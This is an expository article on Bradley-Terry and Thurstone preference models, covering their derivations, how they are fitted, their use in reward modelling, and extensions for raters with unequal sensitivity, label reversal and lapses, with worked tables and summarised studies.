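# Bradley-Terry and Thurstone Preference Models with Rater-Specific Noise and Bias

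## Hidden utilities and noisy comparisons

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are statistical models of choices between two things. Both assign each thing a hidden number, called its utility, and treat every choice as a noisy sign of which utility is higher. Statisticians have fitted them to chess results and taste tests, and chatbot developers use the Bradley-Terry version to turn people's preferences into a training signal. In their basic form, both models assume that the people choosing are interchangeable. Extensions of the models drop that assumption. Some give each person their own noise level, error rate or bias, and others sort people into groups with different preferences.

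Suppose a rater, who may be a person or an AI model, sees two chatbot answers to the same question and labels the better one. The rater might choose the other answer if shown the same pair next week. If 76 of 100 such labels favour the first answer, we can learn more from this split than from any single label. The rater considers the first answer better, but not by enough to choose it every time. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models quantify this difference.

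### True value plus error

The idea goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered people who compare weights, shades of grey or specimens of handwriting. The same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions, so the impression that an item makes must fluctuate around some typical value. Write r₁ and r₂ for the utilities of the two items, and ε₁ and ε₂ for the errors in one look at each. The rater perceives r₁ + ε₁ and r₂ + ε₂ and picks the larger. The first item therefore wins exactly when

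ε₂ − ε₁ < Δ, where Δ = r₁ − r₂.

Δ is the utility gap. The first item wins with the probability that the difference between the errors falls below Δ. Specifying the distribution of the errors completes the model.

Thurstone gave them a normal distribution. In the general form of the law each item has its own spread of errors, and the two errors in one comparison may be correlated. A rater in a generous mood overrates both handwriting samples, for instance, and the shared part of the error cancels. Contrast works the other way: a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, which exaggerates the gap. With a separate correlation for every pair there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions, so Thurstone listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, takes the errors to be independent with the same spread for every item, and uses that spread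 as the unit of measurement. Each error then has variance 1, their difference has variance 2, and

P(first preferred) = Φ(Δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A gap of 1 gives Φ(0.707) = 0.76, the split in the chatbot example. Thurstone ran the calculation backwards: find the point on the normal curve that matches the observed proportion, multiply it by 1.4142, and the result is the gap. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test.

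### The Bradley-Terry model

Using errors from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail, instead of normal errors gives a simpler formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces a psychological explanation for this choice to Thompson and Singh (1967). If an impression is the average of a great many small stimuli, its distribution approaches the normal, whereas if it is the strongest of those stimuli, its distribution approaches the Gumbel for most familiar kinds of stimulus.

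The derivation takes a few lines. Let w_i = e^(r_i) be the "strength" of item i. With Gumbel errors of scale 1, the probability that the perceived value of item i lies below x is exp(−w_i e^(−x)). Item i beats item j if its own value lands at some x while the value of j lies below x. Adding up over all x gives

P(i preferred to j) = ∫ exp(−w_j e^(−x)) · w_i e^(−x) exp(−w_i e^(−x)) dx.

The two exponentials merge into exp(−(w_i + w_j) e^(−x)). The integrand is then w_i/(w_i + w_j) times the density of a Gumbel variable with strength w_i + w_j, and a density integrates to 1. So

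P(i preferred to j) = w_i/(w_i + w_j) = σ(Δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and Δ = r_i − r_j.

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had used it for chess in the late 1920s. The utility gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If answer A beats B two times in three (odds of 2 to 1) and B beats C three times in four (3 to 1), then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Case V predicts 87% from the same two proportions.

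The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone curves typically almost agree, but they must be put on a common scale before they can be compared. The difference between two Gumbel errors has a standard deviation of about 1.81, compared with 1.41 for the difference in Case V. *Normal approximation to logistic distribution* (2010) puts the largest vertical distance between the logistic curve σ and a normal curve at about 0.022 when their standard deviations match, and at 0.017 when the normal curve has a standard deviation of 1.6. A standard deviation of 1.7 keeps the distance below 0.01 everywhere.

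| Utility gap Δ | Bradley-Terry, σ(Δ) | Normal errors, Φ(Δ/1.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 |

Multiplying Case V utilities by about 1.2 converts them to Bradley-Terry utilities. The two models differ mainly in the tails. At a gap of 6 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the worse item wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 5,000 under the normal curve, so one careless label on an easy pair affects a Thurstone fit more. In most data the difference is barely noticeable. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) likens the choice between the two models to the choice between logit and probit curves in biological assay, and reports very similar results from both. Bradley-Terry is more convenient because every evaluation of Φ involves an integral. A good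 Bradley-Terry fit does not confirm that impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, since exponential and Weibull impressions, among others, also lead to w_i/(w_i + w_j). Economists call this class of models random utility models, and *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) still counts variants of these two among the most popular in preference learning.

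### Fitting utilities to comparisons

Let n_ij be the number of labels that prefer item i to item j. If the labels are independent once the utilities are fixed, the log-likelihood of a set of utilities r is

ℓ(r) = Σ n_ij log σ(r_i − r_j), with the sum over all ordered pairs i ≠ j.

The usual estimate is the set of utilities that maximises ℓ. If one of two items wins 7 of 10 comparisons, the estimated gap between their utilities is log(7/3) = 0.85, which makes the predicted share of wins equal the observed 70%. With more items, each utility has to fit several comparisons at once, and a computer finds the best overall fit iteratively.

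The formula uses only differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility changes no probability, so the labels cannot determine a zero point. Software either sets one reference item to zero or makes all the utilities sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) proves that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. Using a reference item with few comparisons makes the estimates for all the other items more uncertain.

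The unit of utility is arbitrary too, for a different reason. If the errors were s times as large, the choice probability would be σ(Δ/s), so a gap of 4 with s = 2 would give the same probability as a gap of 2 with s = 1. Nearly everyone sets s = 1, which measures utility in units of noise. Bierlaire cautions in *Derivation of the logit model* that the scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it. If two groups of raters hold the same opinions but with different amounts of noise, separate fits would give the noisier group smaller utility gaps.

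The likelihood may also have no maximum. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give an example with four items. A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D. A has also beaten C, and B has beaten D, but neither C nor D has ever beaten A or B. Raising the utilities of A and B by any constant and lowering those of C and D by the same amount leaves the comparisons within each pair as probable as before, but makes the wins of A over C and of B over D more probable. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the gap between the two pairs grows, and no finite gap maximizes it.

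Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist, and are unique once the zero point is fixed, if and only if every division of the items into two groups leaves some item in each group that has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from winner to loser for every label, we must be able to follow the arrows from any item to any other. When this condition fails, we may still be able to estimate some relative strengths. Bradley took a real taste test of four products and supposed that two of them had won every comparison against the other two. The estimated gap between the pairs became infinite, but the two losers had met each other 57 times, with a score of 23 to 34, so their relative strength was still 23/34. A common repair, which Chen and colleagues adopt, is to add an imaginary item that has one win and one loss against every real item, and to give these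 comparisons a small weight. This connects the graph and keeps all the estimates finite.

### From scores to reward models

Public chatbot leaderboards fit the classical model well. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In training data for chatbots, the items are instead individual responses to individual prompts, and a typical response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels. If every response had its own free score, each comparison would form a separate graph with two items and one arrow, Ford's condition would fail in every graph, and every estimated gap would be infinite. A list of scores would also not cover responses that nobody has compared yet.

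The way out is to compute the utility from the text. A reward model is a function r_θ(x, y), nowadays a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number. Statisticians had made the same move by 1973, when Springall wrote the strength of an item as a weighted sum of its measured features. Since all responses share θ, a label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar responses elsewhere. Write y⁺ for the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ for the other. The standard loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it, is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, averaged over the labelled pairs:

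L(θ) = −average of log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)).

The loss is log 2, or 0.69, for a pair that the network scores as a tie. It is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so most of the training signal comes from pairs that the network ranks wrongly or scores closely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and points out that there is now more freedom to shift utilities. When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt does not change the likelihood. Scores of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore do not show which of the two responses is better.

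Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule and every pair of responses has some chance of being compared, the reward that minimizes the loss equals the true utility up to an additive constant. In a simulation with about 33,000 comparisons of points on a line, a small network reproduced the two-humped preference curve used to generate the labels. Sun and colleagues showed that, for a smooth enough utility function and a well-trained network, the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the number of labels grows. Both results assume that the form of the noise is known.

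Practitioners usually judge the finished model by a cruder measure, pair accuracy. This is the share of comparisons, normally held out from training, in which the reward model scores the labelled winner higher (r_θ(x, y⁺) > r_θ(x, y⁻)). Random guessing gives 50%. Pair accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score changes the loss but not the pair accuracy. Sun and colleagues argue that the order is enough to pick the best of several responses. But pair accuracy is measured against noisy labels, so on pairs with a true gap of 1, even the true utilities would agree with only 73% of the labels.

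### One rater standing for all

Add a subscript k for the rater and the assumption behind all of this becomes visible:

P(rater k prefers i to j) = σ(r_i − r_j).

The index k appears only on the left-hand side of the equation, so every rater has the same utilities and the same noise. Fitting this model to all the labels together, ignoring the raters' identities, gives a pooled model. k could enter the right-hand side in several ways. Rater k may respond more or less sharply to the utility gap, with sensitivity γ_k; may report the label generated by the shared model with agreement probability η_k and otherwise reverse it; may favor one answer, such as the one shown on the left, with bias b_k; or may belong to a rater type with its own utilities. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, observe that almost all earlier work assumed either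 a single rater or equally accurate raters, and that real data rarely fit these assumptions.

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment describes one person who judges the same pair many times. Thurstone treated applying it to many people who each judge once as a separate step, Case II, and thought this safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the items. Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* then applied Case V to a group of raters on a subject where one would expect such splits.

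We can't tell from the formula whether the step was safe, because the noise could come from two sources. So far, we have assumed that each rater's answers vary at random. Sun and colleagues instead assume that each rater adds fixed personal deviations to the shared utilities and always gives the same answer for a given pair. The randomness then comes from which rater is assigned the pair. If the differences between those deviations follow a logistic distribution across raters, the choice probability is again σ(Δ). With only one label per pair, we therefore can't distinguish raters who are inconsistent from raters who disagree with each other.

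In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two raters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each rater judged every pair five times, so the rater labels can be used to distinguish their preferences. The first rater chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven. Together, the raters chose the three diets 8, 12 and 10 times. A test for differences between the diets, which assumed that the raters agreed, gave a chi-square of 1.07, below the roughly 6 needed to reject equality at the 5% level. The pooled results were similar because the first rater's least favourite diet was the second rater's favourite.

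## Raters who differ in sensitivity to quality

The two raters of roast pork disagreed about which diet was best. Other raters agree about what is better, but some of them notice small differences that the rest miss. The sensitivity model describes raters of this kind. They all share the same utilities, and rater k has a sensitivity γ_k that multiplies the utility gap:

P(rater k prefers the first response) = σ(γ_k Δ).

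The counterpart with normal errors is Φ(γ_k Δ/√2). Jin and colleagues, who call the general form the Heterogeneous Thurstone Model, derive both versions by dividing the errors of rater k by γ_k. The rater perceives r₁ + ε₁/γ_k and r₂ + ε₂/γ_k and picks the larger, so the first response wins when

(ε₂ − ε₁)/γ_k < Δ, or equivalently ε₂ − ε₁ < γ_k Δ.

The difference ε₂ − ε₁ has the same distribution as before, so γ_k Δ replaces Δ in the earlier formulas. A sensitivity of 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. With a sensitivity of 0, the rater picks each response with probability 1/2, whatever the gap. As γ_k grows, the curve steepens towards a step, and a rater with a very large γ_k picks the better response nearly every time, even when the gap is small.

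| Utility gap Δ | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.0000 |

At a gap of 1, the three raters choose the better response 56%, 73% and 98% of the time. The log-odds of rater k's choice are γ_k Δ, so the model makes the strong assumption that the ratio of two raters' log-odds is the same for every pair of responses. A rater who judges close pairs carefully and easy ones carelessly does not fit this assumption.

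Errors alone cannot produce a negative sensitivity, because dividing an error by −2 instead of 2 changes its sign but not its size, and the rater would still favour the better response. Jin and colleagues therefore define an adversarial rater as one who judges item i by C − r_i, for some constant C, which turns every gap Δ into −Δ. A rater with γ = −4 picks the better response only 2% of the time at a gap of 1. If we know to reverse them, this rater's labels are as informative as those of a rater with γ = 4, while labels from a rater with γ near 0 carry almost no information.

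Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, added the same parameter to chatbot ratings, taking it from item response theory, the statistical theory of exams. In that theory, a student of ability a answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(c(a − b)), where c is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker students from stronger ones. In a comparison, the rater takes the place of the exam question, and γ_k takes the place of c. The slope of the curve at Δ = 0 is γ_k/4, so a small difference in quality shifts a sensitive rater's choice probability more. *am-ELO* treats a rater with a negative estimate as anomalous and says a platform should warn or exclude them. An estimate just below zero is weak grounds for doing so, since about half of all raters who choose at random would get a negative estimate.

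### Scale and rationality

Economists had already used this parameter to analyze consumer surveys. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) write a consumer's utility for a product as a weighted sum of its attributes, plus an error divided by a personal scale factor. Multiplying the whole expression by that factor gives the error a standard scale and changes all the weights in the same proportion, without changing any choice. A consumer with half the usual noise therefore behaves exactly like one who has the usual noise and cares twice as much about every attribute. Similarly, a low γ_k may mean that the rater was careless, or that the rater saw the differences and found them unimportant.

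Jordan Louviere had argued since 1999 that much of what looked like variety in taste was variety in scale, meaning how consistently people choose. He, Fiebig and colleagues tested this on ten sets of survey data about medical procedures, mobile phones, food delivery, holidays and charge cards. They compared a model in which every attribute weight varies between people, following a normal distribution, with a model in which only the scale varies and with a combination of the two. With ten attributes, fully flexible variation in the weights takes 55 variances and covariances, whereas variation in scale takes a single number. On two criteria that penalise extra parameters, the combined model did best in seven data sets and the scale-only model in the other three, so in most of the surveys people differed both in what they wanted and in how consistently they chose it.

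Fiebig and colleagues' model also gave each product a constant for how much people liked it for reasons outside the listed attributes. When they let the scale factor multiply these constants too, the estimates often became extreme. Some respondents had chosen the same option nearly every time, whatever its attributes, and the model could fit their choices only with an enormous spread of scales. A positive multiplier can't capture such leanings, because they differ in direction from person to person and it can't turn a liking into a dislike. Fiebig and colleagues fixed the problem by leaving the constants unscaled.

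In reward learning, researchers know the model as Boltzmann rationality. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, give the usual form, in which the rater chooses the first option with probability

exp(β r₁) / (exp(β r₁) + exp(β r₂)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β r₁) gives σ(βΔ), so β is the same as the sensitivity. The formula comes from statistical physics, where β is the inverse of temperature, so a "hot" rater chooses almost at random. This literature calls β the rater's "rationality", but the equivalence that Fiebig and colleagues point out applies here too, so choices alone can't distinguish a rater who reasons badly from one who is nearly indifferent.

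### Sensitivity that depends on the subject

Using a single γ_k for each rater means assuming that the rater is equally sensitive to quality in every comparison. Fiebig and colleagues let the scale vary by writing it as the exponential of a weighted sum, which keeps it positive. The sum can include the person's age or education, or a measure of how similar the options are. A random term for each person accounts for differences between people that the measured traits don't explain.

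In chatbot training, a rater's sensitivity to quality can vary with the subject. A nurse may easily tell which of two answers about drug doses is better but have little idea which of two proofs is correct. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call this the expertise problem and make β, the rater's sensitivity, a function of the pair being compared. In their experiments, each of four simulated raters had a region of expertise, with β highest at its centre and decreasing with distance from it. Pairs that straddled two regions had low β for every rater. PEBBLE, a standard algorithm, learned a reward from the raters' comparisons and used it to train a simulated agent to balance a pole on a cart or to make a two-legged figure walk.

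The walking agent's average final reward over five runs was 259 when the algorithm picked a rater at random for each pair, and 890 when it always asked the rater with the highest β for that pair. On the pole task the averages were 396 and 756, but that difference is uncertain because there were only five runs and the standard deviations were above 330 in both conditions. The algorithm also had access to every rater's true β on every pair, which it would not have in practice, so the gains measure the benefit of knowing raters' expertise perfectly.

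Real raters' sensitivities must be estimated from their labels. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater one sensitivity per subject category. They applied the model to PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations scored by people from many countries. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, which gave them 308 sensitivities to estimate from about 42,000 comparisons. To fix the unit, they set every group's sensitivity on the first topic to 1. These are more constraints than necessary, because groups that share a utility function also share its unit. The extra constraints imply that all 14 groups are equally perceptive about the first topic.

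Liu and colleagues also simulated 20 raters and five categories, with known sensitivities between 0 and 2, to test whether choosing the rater or choosing the comparison reduces error more. With 1,000 labels and random choices of both, the average error in the reward's parameters was 3.30. Choosing only the rater well reduced it to 2.16, choosing only the comparison well reduced it to 1.48, and choosing both well reduced it to 1.25.

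The most sensitive rater is not always the best one to ask. Suppose n labels on one pair come from raters of known sensitivity γ, who pick the better response with probability p = σ(γΔ). We can estimate the gap by taking the log-odds of the observed split and dividing by γ. The variance of this estimate is roughly

1 / (n γ² p(1 − p)).

A larger γ reduces the standard error through γ² but increases it through p(1 − p), which shrinks as the labels become unanimous. Nordio, Tarable and Leonardi (2025), in *Ranking a Set of Objects using Heterogeneous Workers*, find that the error is smallest at about γ = 2.4/|Δ|, where the rater picks the better response 92% of the time. For a gap of 1 and 100 labels, the standard error is 0.81 at γ = 0.25, 0.23 at γ = 1, 0.15 at γ = 2.4 and 0.19 at γ = 4. At γ = 8 the labels would usually all agree, and would then put no upper limit on the gap. Always asking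 the rater with the highest β, as in the experiments on expertise, is therefore the right policy for learning which response is better, but it can be a poor policy for estimating the size of the gap. Nordio and colleagues recommend giving the most sensitive raters the closest pairs.

### What a pooled model makes of unequal raters

A pooled model fits one logistic curve to all the raters' labels. If every rater is equally likely to see any pair, the share of labels that favour the better response is the average of σ(γ_k Δ) over the raters. The logistic curve bends downwards for positive gaps, so when the sensitivities are positive and unequal, this average lies below the curve of a rater with the average sensitivity. The average is also not logistic in shape, because on wide gaps the sensitive raters are already unanimous while the insensitive ones still make mistakes that lower it.

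Suppose half the raters have γ = 0.25 and half have γ = 4. The last column of the table gives the log-odds of the pooled share, which is the gap you would estimate by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to that pair alone.

| True gap | Share preferring the better response | Gap inferred by pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.772 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.811 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.866 | 1.86 |

The unit of utility is arbitrary, so scaling every gap by the same factor would be harmless. But here the largest true gap is eight times the smallest, while the largest inferred gap is only about twice the smallest. No single set of utilities can reproduce such data. If A's utility exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1, the pooled odds are 3.4 to 1 on each pair. Bradley-Terry multiplies these odds and predicts that A beats C 92% of the time, but the true share is 81%. A pooled fit can only approximate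 the data, and its estimates depend on how often each pair was compared.

The order of the utilities is more robust. As long as every sensitivity is positive, the average curve rises with Δ and passes through one half at Δ = 0, so with enough labels a majority favours the better response in every pair. If every pair also comes up equally often, with the same mix of raters, the pooled fit ranks all the responses correctly, because the Bradley-Terry estimates then follow the order of total wins and a better response has more expected wins.

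Without that balance, the pooled ranking can be wrong. If an item is compared only with another item 4 units below it, the pooled estimate of the gap is 1.86. Suppose an equally good item is linked to the same bottom item through a third item halfway between them. The pooled estimate is then 1.46 for each of the two steps, or 2.91 in total (summed before rounding), so this item ranks above the first even though the two are equally good.

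Uneven assignment of raters can do more damage. Let A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and collect 100 labels on each of the three pairs. Raters with γ = 0.25 judge both pairs that include A, and raters with γ = 4 judge B against C. The expected results are:

| Pair | Sensitivity of the raters | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | A 56, B 44 |
| A and C | 0.25 | A 62, C 38 |
| B and C | 4 | B 98, C 2 |

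A wins a majority of its comparisons with each rival, but B has 142 wins in total and A has 118, so the pooled model ranks B first. With C set to zero, it estimates about 1.59 for B and 1.23 for A. Collecting more labels in the same way would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. If we know the sensitivities, we can divide the log-odds on each pair by the γ of its raters and recover the gaps of 1, 2 and 1. A platform that sends difficult material to whichever raters are available could easily produce this pattern.

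Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, studied how pooling affects confidence intervals. They simulated labels from the sensitivity model, with 10 to 100 items and 5 to 20 raters, and repeated each setting 500 times. The 95% intervals from a fitted sensitivity model contained the true utilities about 95% of the time at every sample size. The pooled model's intervals contained them less often, and their coverage fell as the number of labels grew, because the intervals narrowed around estimates that remained wrong. Part of that error may be harmless, because pooled utilities absorb the raters' typical sensitivity and so can differ from the true values by a common factor while staying in the right order.

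### How much the ranking improves

Jin and colleagues measured the effect on rankings by simulating 20 items with utilities between 0 and 1 and nine raters, three in a more accurate group and six in a less accurate one. The first group had a sensitivity γ of 2.5, 5 or 10, and the second had 0.25, 1 or 2.5. A rater with γ = 0.25 is close to useless, and picks the better item only 56% of the time even when the two utilities are as far apart as possible. Each pair appeared twice, and they kept each rater's label with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 0.8. They ran every setting 100 times and compared the estimated ranking with the true one by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

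The table gives the average tau for four settings with Gumbel errors. "Dense" means the simulation kept 80% of the labels, and "sparse" means it kept 20%.

| Sensitivities of the two groups | Labels | Pooled Bradley-Terry | Sensitivity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.25 | dense | 0.879 | 0.964 |
| 10 and 0.25 | sparse | 0.712 | 0.882 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | dense | 0.933 | 0.931 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | sparse | 0.820 | 0.807 |

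Twenty items form 190 pairs. In the first row, the pooled model puts about 11 or 12 of them in the wrong order, compared with 3 or 4 for the sensitivity model. When all nine raters are equally good, the sensitivity model has no advantage, and with sparse labels its nine extra parameters reduce accuracy a little. Normal errors gave similar results. Crowd-BT, which models bad raters as having a fixed chance of reversing a label, did nearly as well as the sensitivity model throughout, scoring 0.962 in the first row.

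Adversarial raters widen the difference between the pooled model and the sensitivity model. Jin and colleagues gave a third of the raters negative sensitivities: one of the three accurate ones and two of the six others. With dense labels and sensitivities of size 10 and 0.25, tau fell to 0.614 for the pooled model and stayed at 0.966 for the sensitivity model, which had learned to invert the reversed labels. With sparse labels, the sensitivity model's average tau was 0.848, but the standard deviation across trials was 0.249, compared with 0.034 without adversaries. A few trials must have gone badly wrong, probably by reversing the whole ranking, since flipping the sign of every utility and every sensitivity together leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

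The gains on real labels were much smaller. In one data set, 624 online workers made 12,728 comparisons of the reading difficulty of 490 text excerpts. Tau was 0.330 for the pooled model and 0.361 for the sensitivity model. Adding a small number of imaginary comparisons to steady the estimates, with the best weight for each method, raised these to 0.347 and 0.376, and Crowd-BT reached 0.374. Each worker supplied only about 20 labels on average, which is little data for estimating a sensitivity. For the other data set, Jin and colleagues asked 199 workers which of two countries has more people, using 15 countries. Tau was 0.752 for the pooled model and 0.790 for the sensitivity model. This means the sensitivity model put 11 of the 105 possible pairs in the wrong order, compared with 13 for the pooled model, and the difference vanished when the imaginary comparisons had more weight.

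Differences in sensitivity are larger when the raters are AI models. Xu and colleagues fitted the sensitivity model to eight AI raters and scaled the sensitivities to a geometric mean of 1. The estimates ran from 0.046, for a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, to 3.51, for a Kimi K2 model. At a utility gap of 1, the Llama model picks the better chatbot 51% of the time and the Kimi model 97%. The two raters that Xu and colleagues had marked as good beforehand received the two highest estimates. Spearman's rank correlation with a reference ranking was 0.832 for the pooled model and 0.921 for the sensitivity model. This comparison is biased towards the sensitivity model, because the reference ranking came from fitting that same model to a larger set of labels.

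A fairer test used human votes as the benchmark. Ten AI raters compared 20 chatbots on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The rank correlation with a Bradley-Terry ranking from the human votes was 0.970 for the pooled model and 0.996 for the sensitivity model. Xu and colleagues also count GPT-4's move from third place to first as a correction. But GPT-4's utility was 0.728 and second-place Claude-v1's was 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so we can't tell from the labels which is better.

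Xu and colleagues stress that a rater's sensitivity, γ_k, measures how sharply the rater discriminates along the ranking that the model has learned from the raters' own labels. A rater with high sensitivity can therefore still be wrong. If most raters prefer longer answers, the fitted utilities will rise with length, and a rater who ignores length and judges by accuracy will receive a low sensitivity.

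## Raters who reverse labels at a fixed rate

A rater with low sensitivity makes most of their mistakes on close pairs. Other mistakes have nothing to do with how close the pair is. A rater may misunderstand the instructions, click the wrong button or stop reading altogether, and then even the easiest pair can come out wrong. Chen and colleagues proposed a model for such mistakes, Crowd-BT, which adds one step to Bradley-Terry. First, the shared utilities generate a label, which favours the first response with probability σ(Δ). Rater k then reports this label with agreement probability η_k, and otherwise reports its reverse. The first response can therefore win in two ways:

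P(rater k prefers the first response) = η_k σ(Δ) + (1 − η_k) σ(−Δ).

Replacing σ(Δ) with Φ(Δ/√2) gives the Thurstone version.

With η_k = 1 the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With η_k = 0.5 it gives 1/2 whatever the difference in utility, so the labels carry no information about the utilities. Chen and colleagues call such a rater a spammer, meaning a person or bot that collects the pay without looking at the items. With η_k = 0 every label is reversed. This rater may be malicious, or may have mistakenly picked the easier text each time instead of the harder one. As with a negative sensitivity, the labels are still useful if we know to reverse them. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes Crowd-BT as a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, with utilities r and −r, in which η_k is the weight on the first.

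The agreement probability η_k is the chance that rater k agrees with a label that is itself random. A rater with η_k = 1 therefore still picks the worse response 27% of the time at a gap of 1, as any Bradley-Terry rater does. In Dawid and Skene's older model, by contrast, each item has one fixed true label, and a perfect rater always reports it.

### Mistakes on easy pairs

Because σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), we can rewrite the model as

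P = (1 − η_k) + (2η_k − 1) σ(Δ).

This is the Bradley-Terry curve compressed vertically to lie between 1 − η_k and η_k. Low sensitivity stretches the curve horizontally instead, so an insensitive rater is almost always right once the gap is wide enough, whereas the probability that a label-reversing rater is right never exceeds η_k. The table compares a rater with γ = 0.5 and a rater with η = 0.765, who are equally reliable at a gap of 1.

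| Utility gap Δ | Picks the better response, γ = 0.5 | Picks the better response, η = 0.765 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.2% | 56.5% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 76% |
| 8 | 98% | 76.5% |

At Δ = 0 the slopes of the two curves are γ/4 and (2η − 1)/4, so for small gaps the models nearly coincide when γ ≈ 2η − 1. Here γ = 0.5 and 2η − 1 = 0.53. Even if we knew the gap exactly, we would need over 100,000 labels at a gap of 0.5 to tell these raters apart with any confidence. At a gap of 4, we would need about 100.

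Psychologists who study perception plot how often an observer detects a signal against the signal's strength, and they call a trial on which the observer wasn't paying attention a lapse. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* shows that lapses compress this curve vertically and leave its shape otherwise unchanged, just as η_k does. Half of all blind guesses are right, so a lapse rate of 5% lowers the ceiling from 100% to 97.5%, as *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out. Guessing on a share λ of pairs has the same effect as η = 1 − λ/2. The rater in the table may therefore be reversing 23.5% of labels or guessing on 47% of pairs, and the labels would look the same.

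One way to measure lapses is to include "catch trials", which are so easy that an attentive observer should get them right. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* cautions that low sensitivity can also cause errors on the easiest trials, and counts only the errors that remain where the curve has levelled off. In the table, the insensitive rater gets 12% of pairs wrong at a gap of 4, which on its own could be mistaken for η = 0.88. Telling the two kinds of rater apart requires clear pairs with at least two different gaps, because an insensitive rater's error rate keeps falling as the gap grows, while a careless rater's stays the same. A platform that collects only close pairs will learn little about which kind of rater it has.

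### The pull of one surprising label

The two models also treat a surprising label differently. Suppose the current utilities put one response well ahead, and a rater prefers the other. Let Δ now be the gap in favour of the response that the rater chose, so Δ is negative. The slope of the label's log-probability with respect to Δ measures how hard the label pulls the utilities towards itself. For the three models, the slope is

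- σ(−Δ) under Bradley-Terry,
- γ σ(−γΔ) under the sensitivity model,
- w − σ(Δ) under Crowd-BT, where w = η σ(Δ) / (η σ(Δ) + (1 − η) σ(−Δ)).

By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that the rater did not reverse this particular label. The table gives the pull for the same two raters.

| Lead of the response that the rater rejected | Bradley-Terry | γ = 0.5 | η = 0.765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
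| 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.001 |

Under Bradley-Terry, a label's pull on the scores grows as the label becomes more implausible, up to a limit of 1. A low sensitivity lowers the limit to γ but doesn't change the pattern. Under Crowd-BT, the pull peaks when the rejected response leads by about 0.6 and then falls toward zero, because a reversal becomes the more likely explanation. At a lead of 4, w is only 0.06.

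Statisticians call an influence that fades in this way "redescending". Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons using a Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that DPO is not robust to mislabelled pairs and proposes a replacement loss with the redescending property.

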